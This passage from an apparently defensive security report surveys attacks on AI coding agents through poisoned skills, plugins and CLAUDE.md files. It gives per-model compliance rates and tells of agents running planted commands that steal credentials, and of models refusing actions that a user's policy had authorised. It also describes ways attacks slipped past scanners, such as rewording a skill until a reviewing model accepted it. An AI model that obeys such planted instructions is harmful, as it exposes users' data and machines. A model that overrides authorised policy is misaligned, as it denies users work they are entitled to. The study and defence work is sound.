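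Neither figure measures completed attacks. Monitoring confirmed that the command executed in only one of 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which they say cut agents off before the command finished. But they also write that 120 seconds was long enough for both agents to invoke or decline the command. The monitoring may have missed some commands, but the study can't show how many of the agents' promises would have led to harm.

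The test request probably raised the rates too, because it told the agent to look through the available skills first and to carry out the necessary steps without asking. Few users would phrase a request that way, and it gave the agent a reason to obey a required first step.

The agents rarely refused outright, identifying the step as unsafe in 112 runs (2%). Qwen Code avoided most of the other attacks by overlooking the step or moving on without running it, and in 74 runs it decided that the step was unrelated to building a web app. It was most resistant to commands that sent data to an outside address, agreeing to 38.5% of them, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

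One skill planted a .pth file, the same type of file that ran the stealer in the agent-framework attack. Gemini CLI responded that it would run the command because the project's guidelines required it. Qwen Code read the script, found that the file would read the system's list of user accounts, and declined to run it.

### Text the model reads and code it never sees

A model can block a malicious instruction only if it has a chance to refuse it. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and two variants, NVIDIA's NemoClaw and the security-focused SeClaw. They planted fake credentials, each with a unique marker, and used a program to check what the agent had written, sent or logged, rather than relying on what it said it would do.

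Of the 406 tasks, 100 involved a malicious skill. In 60 of these, the attack was in the skill's text, such as an instruction to copy credentials into a hidden file or a claim that an earlier audit had approved showing them. Another 20 skills included a script that did its advertised job and also collected credentials. The last 20 included a plugin whose code ran inside the agent program.

Niu and colleagues give NemoClaw's totals and its results for scripts and plugins, and the text results follow by subtraction.

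| Successful attacks on NemoClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in the skill's text | 11 of 60 (18%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Bundled script | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Bundled plugin | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| All skill attacks | 47 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

Opus 4.6 resisted most hostile text, but 36 of its 47 failures came from code. The plugins succeeded with every model on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw because, as with postmark-mcp, the model had no chance to refuse. The plugins' code ran as the agent program started, before the model received any input.

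The scripts are a less clear-cut case because a model can read a script before running it. The user had asked the agent to run the script, and the researchers suggest that Opus 4.6 did worse here because it follows instructions more faithfully. This explanation is tentative because each model had only 20 tasks.

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) also found in *Skill-Inject* that attacks succeed more often through code than through text. Hiding the payload in a script raised the average success rate from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful attacks and from 53.8% to 71.8% for attacks that could pass as legitimate. In many cases, the model ran the script without checking it.

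### How much models differ

Schmotz and colleagues inserted hostile instructions into 23 otherwise ordinary skills and ran them on agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The plainly harmful instructions included encrypting the user's documents for ransom, deleting the file system and sending phishing emails to all the user's contacts. The researchers also tried 36 of these instructions in five places in the skill file and counted how many succeeded in at least one place.

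| Model | Succeeded in a single run | Succeeded in at least one of five places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The results in the two columns come from different sets of attacks and different judging models, so the comparison is rough. Still, an attacker can try several placements before publishing and keep the one that works best.

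A larger or newer model is not necessarily safer. Haiku 4.5 is the smallest of the three Claude models and was the most resistant, while GPT-5.2-Codex complied more than twice as often as GPT-5.2.

Instructions that could pass as legitimate succeeded more often, from 41% of the time with Haiku 4.5 to 79% with Gemini 3 Flash. One told the agent to back up every presentation to an outside server. Some companies do want such backups, so an agent that obeys has not clearly failed. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a rule in the agent's standing instructions that prohibited the action. Across three models, this cut the average rate from 46.8% to 26.1%. When the rule authorised the action instead, the same models carried it out only 43.1% of the time, less often than with no rule. The models therefore followed the user's policy only loosely, and sometimes refused actions the user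 had authorised.

Some models resisted malicious instructions better in later tests. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that is invisible on the page but reaches an agent. They found 43 real attacks and replayed them on five models, each acting as the targeted agent. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, and the other four carried out none.

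This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the same models would resist a poisoned skill, because a skill, unlike a bug report, is supposed to contain instructions for the agent. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) tested skill attacks on models including Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reports that refusals ended some runs before the agent had finished the user's task, yet did not prevent every attack.

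### Claude Code's refusal in a real attack

A model also stopped a real attack during the hackerbot-claw campaign. On 28 February 2026, about ninety minutes after taking over Trivy's repository, the attacker targeted ambient-code/platform, a project that used Claude Code to review pull requests automatically. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the project's entire CLAUDE.md file with instructions for Claude Code to deface the project's front page, commit unauthorised changes and post a fake approval.

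According to Cohen, Claude Code identified the attack within 82 seconds and posted a warning that it had not followed the instructions. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried a milder version, presenting the same kind of instructions as a "consistency policy", and Claude Code detected that too. At the campaign's five other targets, either the attack succeeded or a person closed the pull request.

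The case shows that a model can defend against a live attacker who adapts. But Claude Code was reviewing the pull request, so it had to examine the replaced file critically. An agent that loads an installed skill has no such reason for suspicion. The attacker's demands were also blatant. In Forever Security's tests, Claude Code accepted a planted CLAUDE.md about half the time when the file asked only for a plausible change to a web address.

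### What raises and lowers the rate

Three of these studies tested Gemini 3 Flash. It agreed to about 96% of the preflight commands and carried out 62% of the plainly harmful instructions in *Skill-Inject*. On OpenClaw, the skill attacks other than plugins succeeded in 49 of 80 tasks, or 61%. The model was the same, so the gap of more than 30 points between the first result and the other two must come from differences in the attacks, set-up and scoring.

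Agents are more likely to follow malicious instructions that resemble routine set-up, such as a preflight check, because they have little reason to question them. Opus 4.6 refused most of the hostile text in Niu and colleagues' test, but obeyed all five of Pluto Security's payloads, which imitated project conventions and reached it through a trusted channel. Placement also matters. When Schmotz and colleagues added a supporting sentence to the skill's description, which the agent loads at start-up, the average rate across three models rose from 46.8% to 64.5%.

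The program around the model, often called the harness, also affects how often attacks succeed. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of poisoned project folders, GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenCode, another coding agent. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant combination. On SeClaw, 24 of the 100 skill attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with 77 on OpenClaw. SeClaw doesn't load plugins bundled with skills, which accounts for 20 of the 53 attacks it avoided.

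The studies disagree about whether the user's request matters. *Beyond the Payload* reports that attacks succeeded most often and drew the fewest warnings when the user asked the agent to run a project's tests, whichever agent and model the researchers used. Schmotz and colleagues tried four versions of the user's task and found no significant difference. The type of attack may explain the disagreement. In a project folder, the task affects which files the agent opens, whereas an agent that uses a skill reads the skill's instructions whatever the request.

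Permission settings determine what happens once the model has agreed to a malicious instruction. Yang and colleagues let their agents run commands without asking, as the Trivy attacker did by switching off confirmations. With confirmations on, someone would have had to approve each command, so the 96% estimates how often a person would need to catch the attack. The study didn't test how often people would catch it.

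### Test skills and real ones

The skills in these tests are mostly synthetic. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sites, and 86.3% of them used a fake prerequisite, as the ClawHavoc skills did. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection. Most users who encountered a malicious skill would therefore have encountered this trick, so an average over many kinds of attack may not predict how their agent would have responded. But the collection includes only skills that someone had identified as malicious.

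Guo and colleagues also generated their own malicious skills, had a real coding agent load each one in a sandbox, and kept those that did the intended harm. Attacks through code passed this check 94.5% of the time, and attacks through text 75.8%. The researchers used the failures to improve later attempts, so these figures aren't compliance rates, but they do show that agents complete many such attacks rather than only agreeing to.

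All these results go out of date quickly. *Skill-Inject* tested Anthropic's 4.5 models in February, and by October researchers were testing the 5.5 models. Newer models may do better, but Yang and colleagues point out that developers could train models to recognise published test attacks. A model could then score well on an old test without being any better at spotting attacks with new wording.

### What a 5% rate means across 10,000 installs

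Suppose 10,000 people install a poisoned skill on separate machines, and each agent uses it once. If the agents follow its instructions 5% of the time, which is lower than any rate in the *Skill-Inject* table, the expected number of compromised machines is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500.

Repeated use raises the risk. If each use carried an independent 5% chance of compromise, a user would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting through ten uses safely, and the other 40% of users, around 4,000 people, would be compromised. The true figure would probably lie between 500 and 4,000, because a model that has refused a text once is likely to refuse it again.

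The expected number of victims falls below one only if the model complies less than once in 10,000 attempts, and none of these tests is large enough to show that. Four models carried out none of the 43 attacks from GitHub, but a model that complied 5% of the time would have about a one in nine chance of refusing all 43.

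## Vetting components before use

Even a model that refuses most malicious instructions will obey some, so it is safer to keep poisoned components away from the agent. Vetting means examining a component and its publisher before allowing its use. A reviewer can check the files against rules and known malware, have a language model read them, or run the component in isolation and watch what it does. The reviewer can also find out who published it and whether the release matches its source code.

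### Rules and signatures

A signature identifies known malware, and a rule describes a suspicious pattern, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. Checking for either is fast and takes little computing power, but it finds only what someone has already described.

Guo and colleagues tested such tools on all of MalSkillBench, which contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The malicious skills consist of 703 from public sites, 3,214 that the researchers generated, and 27 from the test files of existing detectors. The harmless skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub. The researchers measured recall, the share of malicious skills that a detector flags, and false alarms, the harmless skills that it flags.

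VirusTotal's recall was 21.6% on the whole collection but 87.9% on the 703 skills from public sites. It caught 99.3% of the skills that deliver conventional malware, which make up most of the 703, but only three of the 33 that mainly stole credentials. The researchers had found the 703 skills through published reports, so antivirus companies had probably had time to add the malware to their databases. When the Yahoo Finance skill was new, every antivirus program missed it.

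VirusTotal also flagged only four of the 4,000 harmless skills. This understates its false-positive rate, because ClawHub was already using VirusTotal to block malicious skills, which would have removed many of the skills it flagged.

VentureBeat reports that none of the three major scanners for Anthropic's skills examines the test files bundled with a skill as code that could run.

### A language model as reviewer

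A language model can read a skill's instructions and scripts together and check whether the advertised task justifies each step. This catches considerably more malicious skills but also produces more false alarms, because legitimate skills also install programs, run commands and request tokens.

A scanner by the software company Sentry, which combines rules with Claude Haiku 4.5, had the highest recall on MalSkillBench, 98.4%, but it also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills. It caught 97.6% of attacks made through text, although according to the paper's abstract the strongest detector "collapses" on them. Other detectors did worse on text than on code, such as Tencent's, which caught 99.2% of attacks through code and 74.8% of attacks through text.

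Many of these scanners send a company's files to an outside model. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built around a model small enough to run on a team's own machine. Ordinary code first lists each sensitive action in the skill and the passage where it occurs. The model then identifies from SKILL.md what the skill is for and what access that purpose requires, compares this with the list, and gives a verdict. When the researchers removed the step that establishes the purpose, recall on one collection fell from 96% to 29%.

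Etteib and colleagues tested their attention-based detector on 141 skills, 21 of them malicious. It found 11 of the 21 when it passed the five passages that drew the most attention to the judging model, and 12 when it passed ten. The same judge found 10 when it examined every passage. No version flagged any of the 120 harmless skills, but with so few in the test, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

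The first six rows of the table come from Guo and colleagues, the SkillLite rows from Ou and colleagues, and the last row from Etteib and colleagues.

| Detector | Test collection | Recall | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | MalSkillBench | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk's scanner | MalSkillBench | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | MalSkillBench | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Tencent's scanner | MalSkillBench | 86.6% | 15.5% |
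| Cisco's scanner with a language model | MalSkillBench | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry's scanner with a language model | MalSkillBench | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| SkillLite | MalSkillBench | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| SkillLite | SkillTrustBench, 2,863 malicious and 1,643 harmless skills | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| SkillLite | 157 malicious skills confirmed by Liu and colleagues, and 299 harmless ones | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention-based detector, five passages | 21 malicious and 120 harmless skills | 52.4% | 0% |

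SkillLite did worst on the malicious skills that real attackers had published. Ou and colleagues explain that it mostly missed skills whose sensitive steps seemed to fit their stated purpose. On the same collection, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, run with a small language model, flagged 20.9% of the malicious skills and 20.7% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. SkillSpector might have done better with a stronger model. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Wenbo Guo helped create both MalSkillBench and SkillLite.

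All these figures come from attackers who had not tuned their skills against the detector. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, reports that the company's researchers got malicious skills past ClawHub's checks, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. They devised and built three of their four skills in less than an hour. The fourth took a few hours because they had to reword its explanation until the reviewing model accepted it. An attacker who can run the same scanner can keep revising a skill until it passes.

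Trail of Bits also found that Anthropic's own skills for Office documents contain a workaround that loads compiled code into another program, which would look alarming in a skill from an unknown author. The language model in Cisco's scanner rated the workaround low risk because the skill explained why it was there, but a malicious author can supply an explanation too.

### Running the component and watching

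Running a component shows what it does, even when its text is misleading. Guo and colleagues ran the skills they had generated and recorded, for up to six minutes, which files, programs and network connections the agent and its child programs used. Successful code attacks left a median of seven of the traces the researchers had predicted.

Those researchers knew what to look for because they had specified the attack. A team testing a stranger's skill doesn't have that knowledge, so the result doesn't show how often such a team would notice something wrong. The run also shows nothing about behaviour triggered only by a date, a particular file or a later instruction. Some harmful behaviour, such as money-radar's advice to use links that paid its publisher, leaves no suspicious trace.

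The tester needs to record what a component sends as well as the network addresses it contacts. A log of addresses alone would not have exposed postmark-mcp, which contacted only Postmark.

### Publisher and source

A publisher check determines whether the account offering a component belongs to the people who make the product. It requires no judgement about the component's content, so clever wording can't defeat it, but it fails when an attacker publishes through the genuine account.

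Reviewers can next check whether the release was built from the public source code. This check would have exposed the tampered Trivy and Nx releases, but not TanStack's, which came with valid build records.

### When malicious skills are rare

A detector's accuracy can look impressive while most of its alerts are wrong. Suppose that a registry holds 1,000 skills and two are malicious, which is close to the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed in their survey. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate scans them all:

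```
malicious skills flagged:  2 × 0.95 = 1.9
harmless skills flagged:   998 × 0.05 = 49.9
alerts that are real:      1.9 / (1.9 + 49.9) = 3.7%
```

About two of roughly 52 alerts are real. If a person needs 15 minutes to investigate each alert, reviewing them all to find the two malicious skills takes about 13 hours.

At the rates measured on MalSkillBench, Sentry's scanner would raise about 236 alerts on the same registry and usually find both malicious skills. VirusTotal would raise one or two alerts but would miss both malicious skills more often than not. Recall alone doesn't show this trade-off because it doesn't count false alerts. Attention Tracker, a tool designed for a different kind of prompt injection, reached 100% recall in Guo and colleagues' test by flagging every skill, including all 4,000 harmless ones.

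A 5% false alarm rate would have produced more than 6,700 false alerts across the marketplaces that Etteib and colleagues scanned, so they set a high threshold. They reported 83% precision, based on 131 malicious skills and 27 false alarms. This figure excludes offensive security tools and 121 skills on which the reviewers disagreed. If all 121 were harmless, the precision would be 47%.

The low base rate is a smaller problem for a team than for a registry. A team that vets 20 skills using the detector with the 5% false-positive rate can expect about one false alarm, which is easy to investigate. A clean result is less informative than it seems. In the example, a skill that passes has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being malicious, but a skill picked at random already had only a 1 in 500 chance. The calculation also doesn't account for attackers who test their skills against the scanner before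 publishing them.

### AIR's fake skill

In June 2026 the security company AIR reported an experiment in which a skill passed its checks and then changed what it made agents do, although its own files had not changed. According to *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026), Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published the report on 22 June and said the preparation had taken less than an hour.

Their skill, brand-landingpage, interviewed the user about a brand and then built a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. It was competently written and contained no malicious code. Its opening steps told the agent to consult the Stitch documentation as the "ground truth", install the required software if it was missing, and handle the technical details without bothering the user. The documentation link, near the end of the file, pointed to a domain that included the name Stitch but belonged to AIR.

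The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with around 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and it then appeared under the collection's star count. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to inspect a skill before installing it.

At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those on skills.sh, rated the skill safe. After enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but an attacker could have used the same step to run an infostealer.

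AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The company counted them from data its script sent back, and nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, also attributes the figure to AIR. The company was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills, so it stood to gain from a large number. Its claim that it could have taken full control of every agent is also unconfirmed.

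Hoppe read the skill, its submission and its review on GitHub, and found the steps that AIR described. The skill was still available there on 23 September. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), a scanner's audit published on skills.sh on 23 April, mistakenly rated a skill with that name and link as safe. It noted the instruction to install software from the documentation page, but described AIR's domain as the vendor's and the step as standard.

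The audit therefore missed the attack even though it examined the line that carried it. A reviewer who compared the domain with Google's own would have caught it. ClawHub's automatic review of a similar Stitch skill, which may have no connection with AIR, did ask the publisher for "an explicit, trusted install source", such as the name of the official package.

A check covers only what is present when it is run. A scanner that followed AIR's link before the switch would have read Google's real instructions, and running the skill in isolation would have installed the real software. Rescanning the skill daily would have shown the same files. The Paperclip attacker also waited, but altered the skills themselves, so a second scan could at least have covered the new text. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation already warns, for this reason, about skills that fetch outside pages.

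### A vetting procedure for a team

Trail of Bits advises organisations to avoid public skill marketplaces for agents with sensitive access and to keep their own collection. Hoppe goes further and recommends writing your own skills. For a short skill, this is often quicker than vetting someone else's. A team that wants to use outside components can first list what its agents already have installed, then take each component through these steps.

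1. Find the owner. Start at the product's official website and follow its link to the component. Compare the full account name with the one on the registry. Don't count stars or downloads as evidence.
2. Compare the release with its source. Download the files that users would receive and compare them with the public code for the same version. If earlier releases carried a signed build record, reject one that lacks it.
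3. List the permissions it asks for. Write down which files, accounts and services the task requires before reading the component's own explanation. Refuse anything beyond that list unless someone on the team can justify it.
4. Check every outside link. Find out who owns each domain. Replace an instruction to follow a web page with the name and version of an official package, or with a saved copy of the page that someone has read.
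5. Read the scripts and secondary files. Include tests, hidden files, hooks and anything that runs at installation or start-up. Reject files that nobody can read, such as encoded text, unexplained compiled code or a document padded to an enormous length.
6. Run it in isolation. Use a fresh virtual machine with fake credentials, and leave out the programs that the component depends on, so that its set-up instructions take effect. Give the agent several ordinary tasks, and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and what it sends.
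7. Add it to an approved internal list. Store the copy that the team reviewed, with the reviewer's name and the date, and let agents install only from that list. A new version goes back to the first step.

The reviewer can run a scanner between the fifth and sixth steps and recheck whatever it flags, but a clean result shouldn't count as approval.

The first step would have stopped postmark-mcp and the Paperclip clones. The fourth would have stopped most of ClawHavoc, because no official OpenClaw program came in a password-protected archive from a stranger's account. It would also have stopped AIR's skill if the reviewer had looked up who owned the domain. The fifth would have caught the padded README in omnicogg.

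The procedure works less directly against tampered releases of genuine software. A careful reviewer could have found signs of tampering in the Tensorlake, agent-framework and Claude Code releases, but these arrived as updates to products many teams already trusted, and some were available for only a few hours. The approved list would have helped mainly by delaying updates until others had discovered the problem.

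None of the steps applies to the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, because nobody chose to install it.

### OWASP's list of skill risks

OWASP has published a Top 10 list for agent skills alongside its lists for language models and for agents. According to SecureFlag's *Inside the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), the new list covers what skills do when they run and how they are distributed. It applies to skills and similar extensions for OpenClaw, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and VS Code, and OWASP (2026) classes it as an incubator project, meaning it is at an early stage. The list draws on incidents such as ClawHavoc, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026).

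The table matches each risk with an example and with the steps of the procedure that address it.

| OWASP's risk | Example | Steps that address it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious skills | ClawHavoc | All |
| Supply chain compromise | The worm in Tensorlake's genuine package | Source, scripts, isolated run |
| Over-privileged skills | A note-taking skill that asks for access to email | Permissions |
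| Insecure metadata | The fake "clawhub" skill that claimed to be the registry's official tool | Owner |
| Unsafe deserialization (loading data in a way that can run code) | LangSmith's library, which created software objects from downloaded prompts | None, since the flaw is in the software that loads the component |
| Weak isolation | An agent that runs skills with all the user's permissions | None |
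| Update drift | The Paperclip clones, altered after six days | Approved list |
| Poor scanning | The TradingView assistant that passed ClawHub's audit | Scripts, isolated run |
| No governance | A company that doesn't know which skills its staff have installed | Approved list |
| Cross-platform reuse | A skill whose tool list Claude Code checks but Anthropic's agent-building kit ignores | Isolated run, if it uses the team's own agent |

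OWASP rates the last two, missing governance and reuse across platforms, as medium risks. It recommends an inventory, audits and identity controls for missing governance, and a universal format and a fresh check on each platform for reuse. Weak isolation needs a different kind of defence, because inspecting a component doesn't change what the agent can reach once the component is running.

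## Pinning components to a reviewed version

A team's approval of a component covers only the files it reviewed. Pinning the component to an exact version or content hash keeps agents on those files. A content hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so an installer can detect a change by recalculating the hash and comparing it with that of the reviewed file.

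### From a version range to a stored hash

Most releases have a three-part number, and publishers raise the last part for small fixes. A JavaScript project could request postmark-mcp in either of these ways:

```
"postmark-mcp": "~1.0.0"     any 1.0.x release
"postmark-mcp": "1.0.15"     this release only
```

With the first line, the next update could have installed 1.0.16, the version that began copying users' emails to the publisher, while the second would have kept the project on 1.0.15, the last clean version. When a developer adds a package, npm by default records an even wider range, which accepts any later release that starts with 1. Ranges also rely on the publisher to number releases honestly, and this publisher numbered the malicious change as a small fix. If an agent's settings file names an MCP server without a version, a new computer gets the latest release.

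Pinning a package to an exact version does not pin its dependencies, the other packages it loads. Most packages have dependencies and often accept a range of versions for them. A lockfile pins these too by listing the exact version and content hash of every package in the project, including dependencies of dependencies. When attackers released a malicious version of the keyv library in August 2026, many projects that did not list keyv themselves could have received it through another package. A lockfile written before the attack would have kept them on the older version, as long as nobody updated the lockfile.

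Skills and plugins often come directly from a Git repository. Git identifies each commit, or saved state of a project, by a hash that depends on its files and history. Branches and version labels are names that the repository's owner can move to another commit. In March 2026, attackers moved the version labels of Trivy's build component. Workflows that named a label ran the attackers' code, but a workflow that gave the hash of an earlier commit would not have. Red Hat warns about workflows that name a project's main branch, because every run executes whatever is on the branch at that moment, often with access to deployment keys or cloud secrets.

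An agent can also store a hash of each MCP tool description when the user approves the server, and raise an alarm if the hash changes. This would expose the rug pull that Invariant Labs described, but not the attack through postmark-mcp, whose publisher changed the code behind the tool. The alarm needs to show the old and new text side by side, since a changed hash could mean either a corrected typo or an added instruction to read SSH keys.

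| What the team pins | What stays the same | What can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version range | The first part or parts of the version number | The code, with every new release in the range |
| Exact version | The package's own release | Its dependencies |
| Lockfile with hashes | The package and all its dependencies | Anything the program downloads while running |
| Git commit hash | Every file in the repository | Packages and pages that those files tell the agent to fetch |
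| Hash of a tool description | The text that the model reads about the tool | The server's code and its replies |

### Plugin4Shell: pins that nobody checked

A hash protects the user only if a program checks the downloaded component against it. On 17 September 2026, AIR, the company behind the fake brand-landingpage skill, published details of a flaw that let attackers bypass commit pins in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes working attacks on all four.

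A plugin marketplace is a catalogue where an agent looks up the repository that holds each plugin and, if the marketplace pins its plugins, the hash of the approved commit. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the agents requested that commit but never verified that they had received it. Git can interpret some names in more than one way, so someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the same request return different code, and the agent would still report a normal installation of the pinned commit. To prevent this, the agent can check which commit is in the folder after fetching the plugin and stop if it doesn't match the pin. According to Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the fix takes one line of code.

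The attack could also reach plugins that people had already installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the attacker's code could arrive without any action by the user when the marketplace moved its pin to a newer approved commit. The attacker needed control of the repository, either as the plugin's author or by taking it over. AIR argues that takeovers happen at scale, citing its finding that 925 skills used by 134,000 agents "were hijacked" from their maintainers. Its summary doesn't make clear whether criminals took over those skills or AIR's researchers did so as a demonstration.

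The number of agents exposed in practice was probably much smaller than the millions in AIR's headline. The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot required misleading names that GitHub rejects, so it worked only for plugins hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. The attack on Gemini CLI didn't have this limit. AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, although Noma had reported AgentSmith, the flaw in LangChain's prompt library, almost two years earlier. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected.

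Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.179* reproduces Anthropic's notes for the fixed version.

| Agent | Response | What the vendor's notices contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Nine release notes, none of which mentions the pin check |
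| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No matching changelog entry, and documentation that describes pinned installs as immune to branch changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June, and told AIR in August that it would not patch the older program |

GitHub says in its defence that its site blocks branches and tags that imitate commit hashes, according to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers reply that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts. Their objection is sound, because the weakness is in the agent and GitHub can't control the names that other hosts allow. Until Copilot has the check, a company can reduce the risk by allowing only plugins hosted on GitHub.

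Google advises users to switch to Antigravity, which avoids this flaw because it has no plugin pinning to bypass, according to Help Net Security. Users who switch may therefore lose the ability to keep a plugin at its reviewed commit.

### Waiting before installing a release

Teams have to update pinned versions eventually, and those that update as soon as a release appears can install malware before anyone has examined it. A waiting period reduces this risk by requiring a release to be public for a set time before anyone installs it. Some package managers, including pnpm, an alternative to npm, can enforce this automatically. With other components, someone has to turn off automatic updates and check release dates.

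Five of the attacks provide a rough test. The table is for a user who installs the malicious version as soon as the rule allows and stops using it when the problem becomes known.

| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Exposure with a 1-day wait | Exposure with a 7-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tensorlake | 11 minutes | None | None |
| Claude Code extension | 11 hours | None | None |
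| Amazon Q | About 6 days, to AWS's first notice | 5 days | None |
| postmark-mcp | About 8 days | 7 days | 1 day |
| Paperclip clones | About 22 days | 21 days | 15 days |

A one-day wait would have kept out two of the five attacks, and a seven-day wait would have stopped three. The longer wait would also have shortened the exposure to postmark-mcp from eight days to one. One day would have been enough to avoid the malicious versions of Nx, which npm removed within about four hours. One day is therefore enough for attacks on popular packages that researchers scan as they appear. A week helps when discovery takes longer, but five cases, all of them attacks that were caught, are too few to identify an ideal period.

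The waiting period has to restart with every change. Under a seven-day rule that counted from the Paperclip clones' first appearance on 5 July, a user could have installed the malicious text on 12 July, a day after the attacker added it. Skills on GitHub have no fixed release dates, and the author's computer supplies the date on a Git commit, so an attacker can backdate a commit. A team should count from the day its own tools first recorded the commit.

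### What waiting costs

Pinning also delays security fixes, and users can't always tell which updates contain one. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 listed repairs to scrolling and dropped connections, and contained nothing to suggest the update was urgent. According to Digital Matters, by 18 September none of the four vendors had published an advisory on Plugin4Shell, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier that security scanners use to recognise known flaws.

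OpenCode, another coding agent, had a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* reports that a malicious remote MCP server could run code on a Windows developer's machine during login. The company behind OpenCode fixed the flaw on 28 September 2026 without a CVE number or an advisory, and Pillar Security disclosed it on 19 October. A team with a seven-day wait would have received the fix on 5 October, but one that kept its pin until it heard of a problem would have stayed vulnerable for three weeks after the fix, with no warning from its scanners. Pins therefore need regular scheduled updates as well as a minimum wait.

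Most teams will want to let urgent fixes skip the wait, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. The newest version may also be no safer, as with agent-framework's second malicious release. An exception is safer if the vendor has published an advisory that names the fixed version, though this doesn't help with fixes that vendors make silently.

Waiting also works only if someone else finds the problem first. That doesn't always require a victim, because researchers who scan npm can detect a worm like Tensorlake's before anyone installs it. But Phorion noticed the Claude Code extension through suspicious activity on users' machines, which would have appeared a week later if everyone had waited a week. Code that does nothing for its first ten days would also get past a seven-day rule unless a researcher read it.

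### Components that a pin can't hold

Pinning does not protect against a component that was already malicious when the team approved it, such as a ClawHavoc skill. This may be the most common case for MCP servers, since OX Security reported that 82% of the malicious ones were malicious from the first version it observed.

With a remote MCP server, the user has no files to pin, and the publisher can change the program between requests. Checking the tool descriptions against a stored hash can catch new instructions added there, but the server's replies also enter the model's input, and a stored hash can't verify replies that are meant to vary. If the publisher of a remote email service started keeping copies of messages, nothing would change on the user's side. A team that needs a fixed version has to run the server itself, which is possible only if the publisher releases the code.

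A pin also doesn't cover pages that a skill fetches while running, so it would not have stopped AIR's brand-landingpage skill or the commission-earning money-radar. A team can save a copy of the page in the skill and pin both, but this doesn't work for skills meant to fetch current information. A pinned skill can also have the agent install a package without specifying a version, so the agent gets the newest version at the time.

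### What signatures and provenance guarantee

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show who made it. A publisher can also digitally sign the files with a private key that only the publisher should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly those files. A signed build record, called provenance, links a release to its source.

| Check | What a valid result establishes | What it leaves open |
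| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinned hash | These are the files the team approved | Whether the reviewers missed something |
| Publisher's signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed these files | Whether the publisher is honest and still controls the key |
| Provenance | This repository and workflow produced the files | Whether an attacker had changed the code or the workflow |

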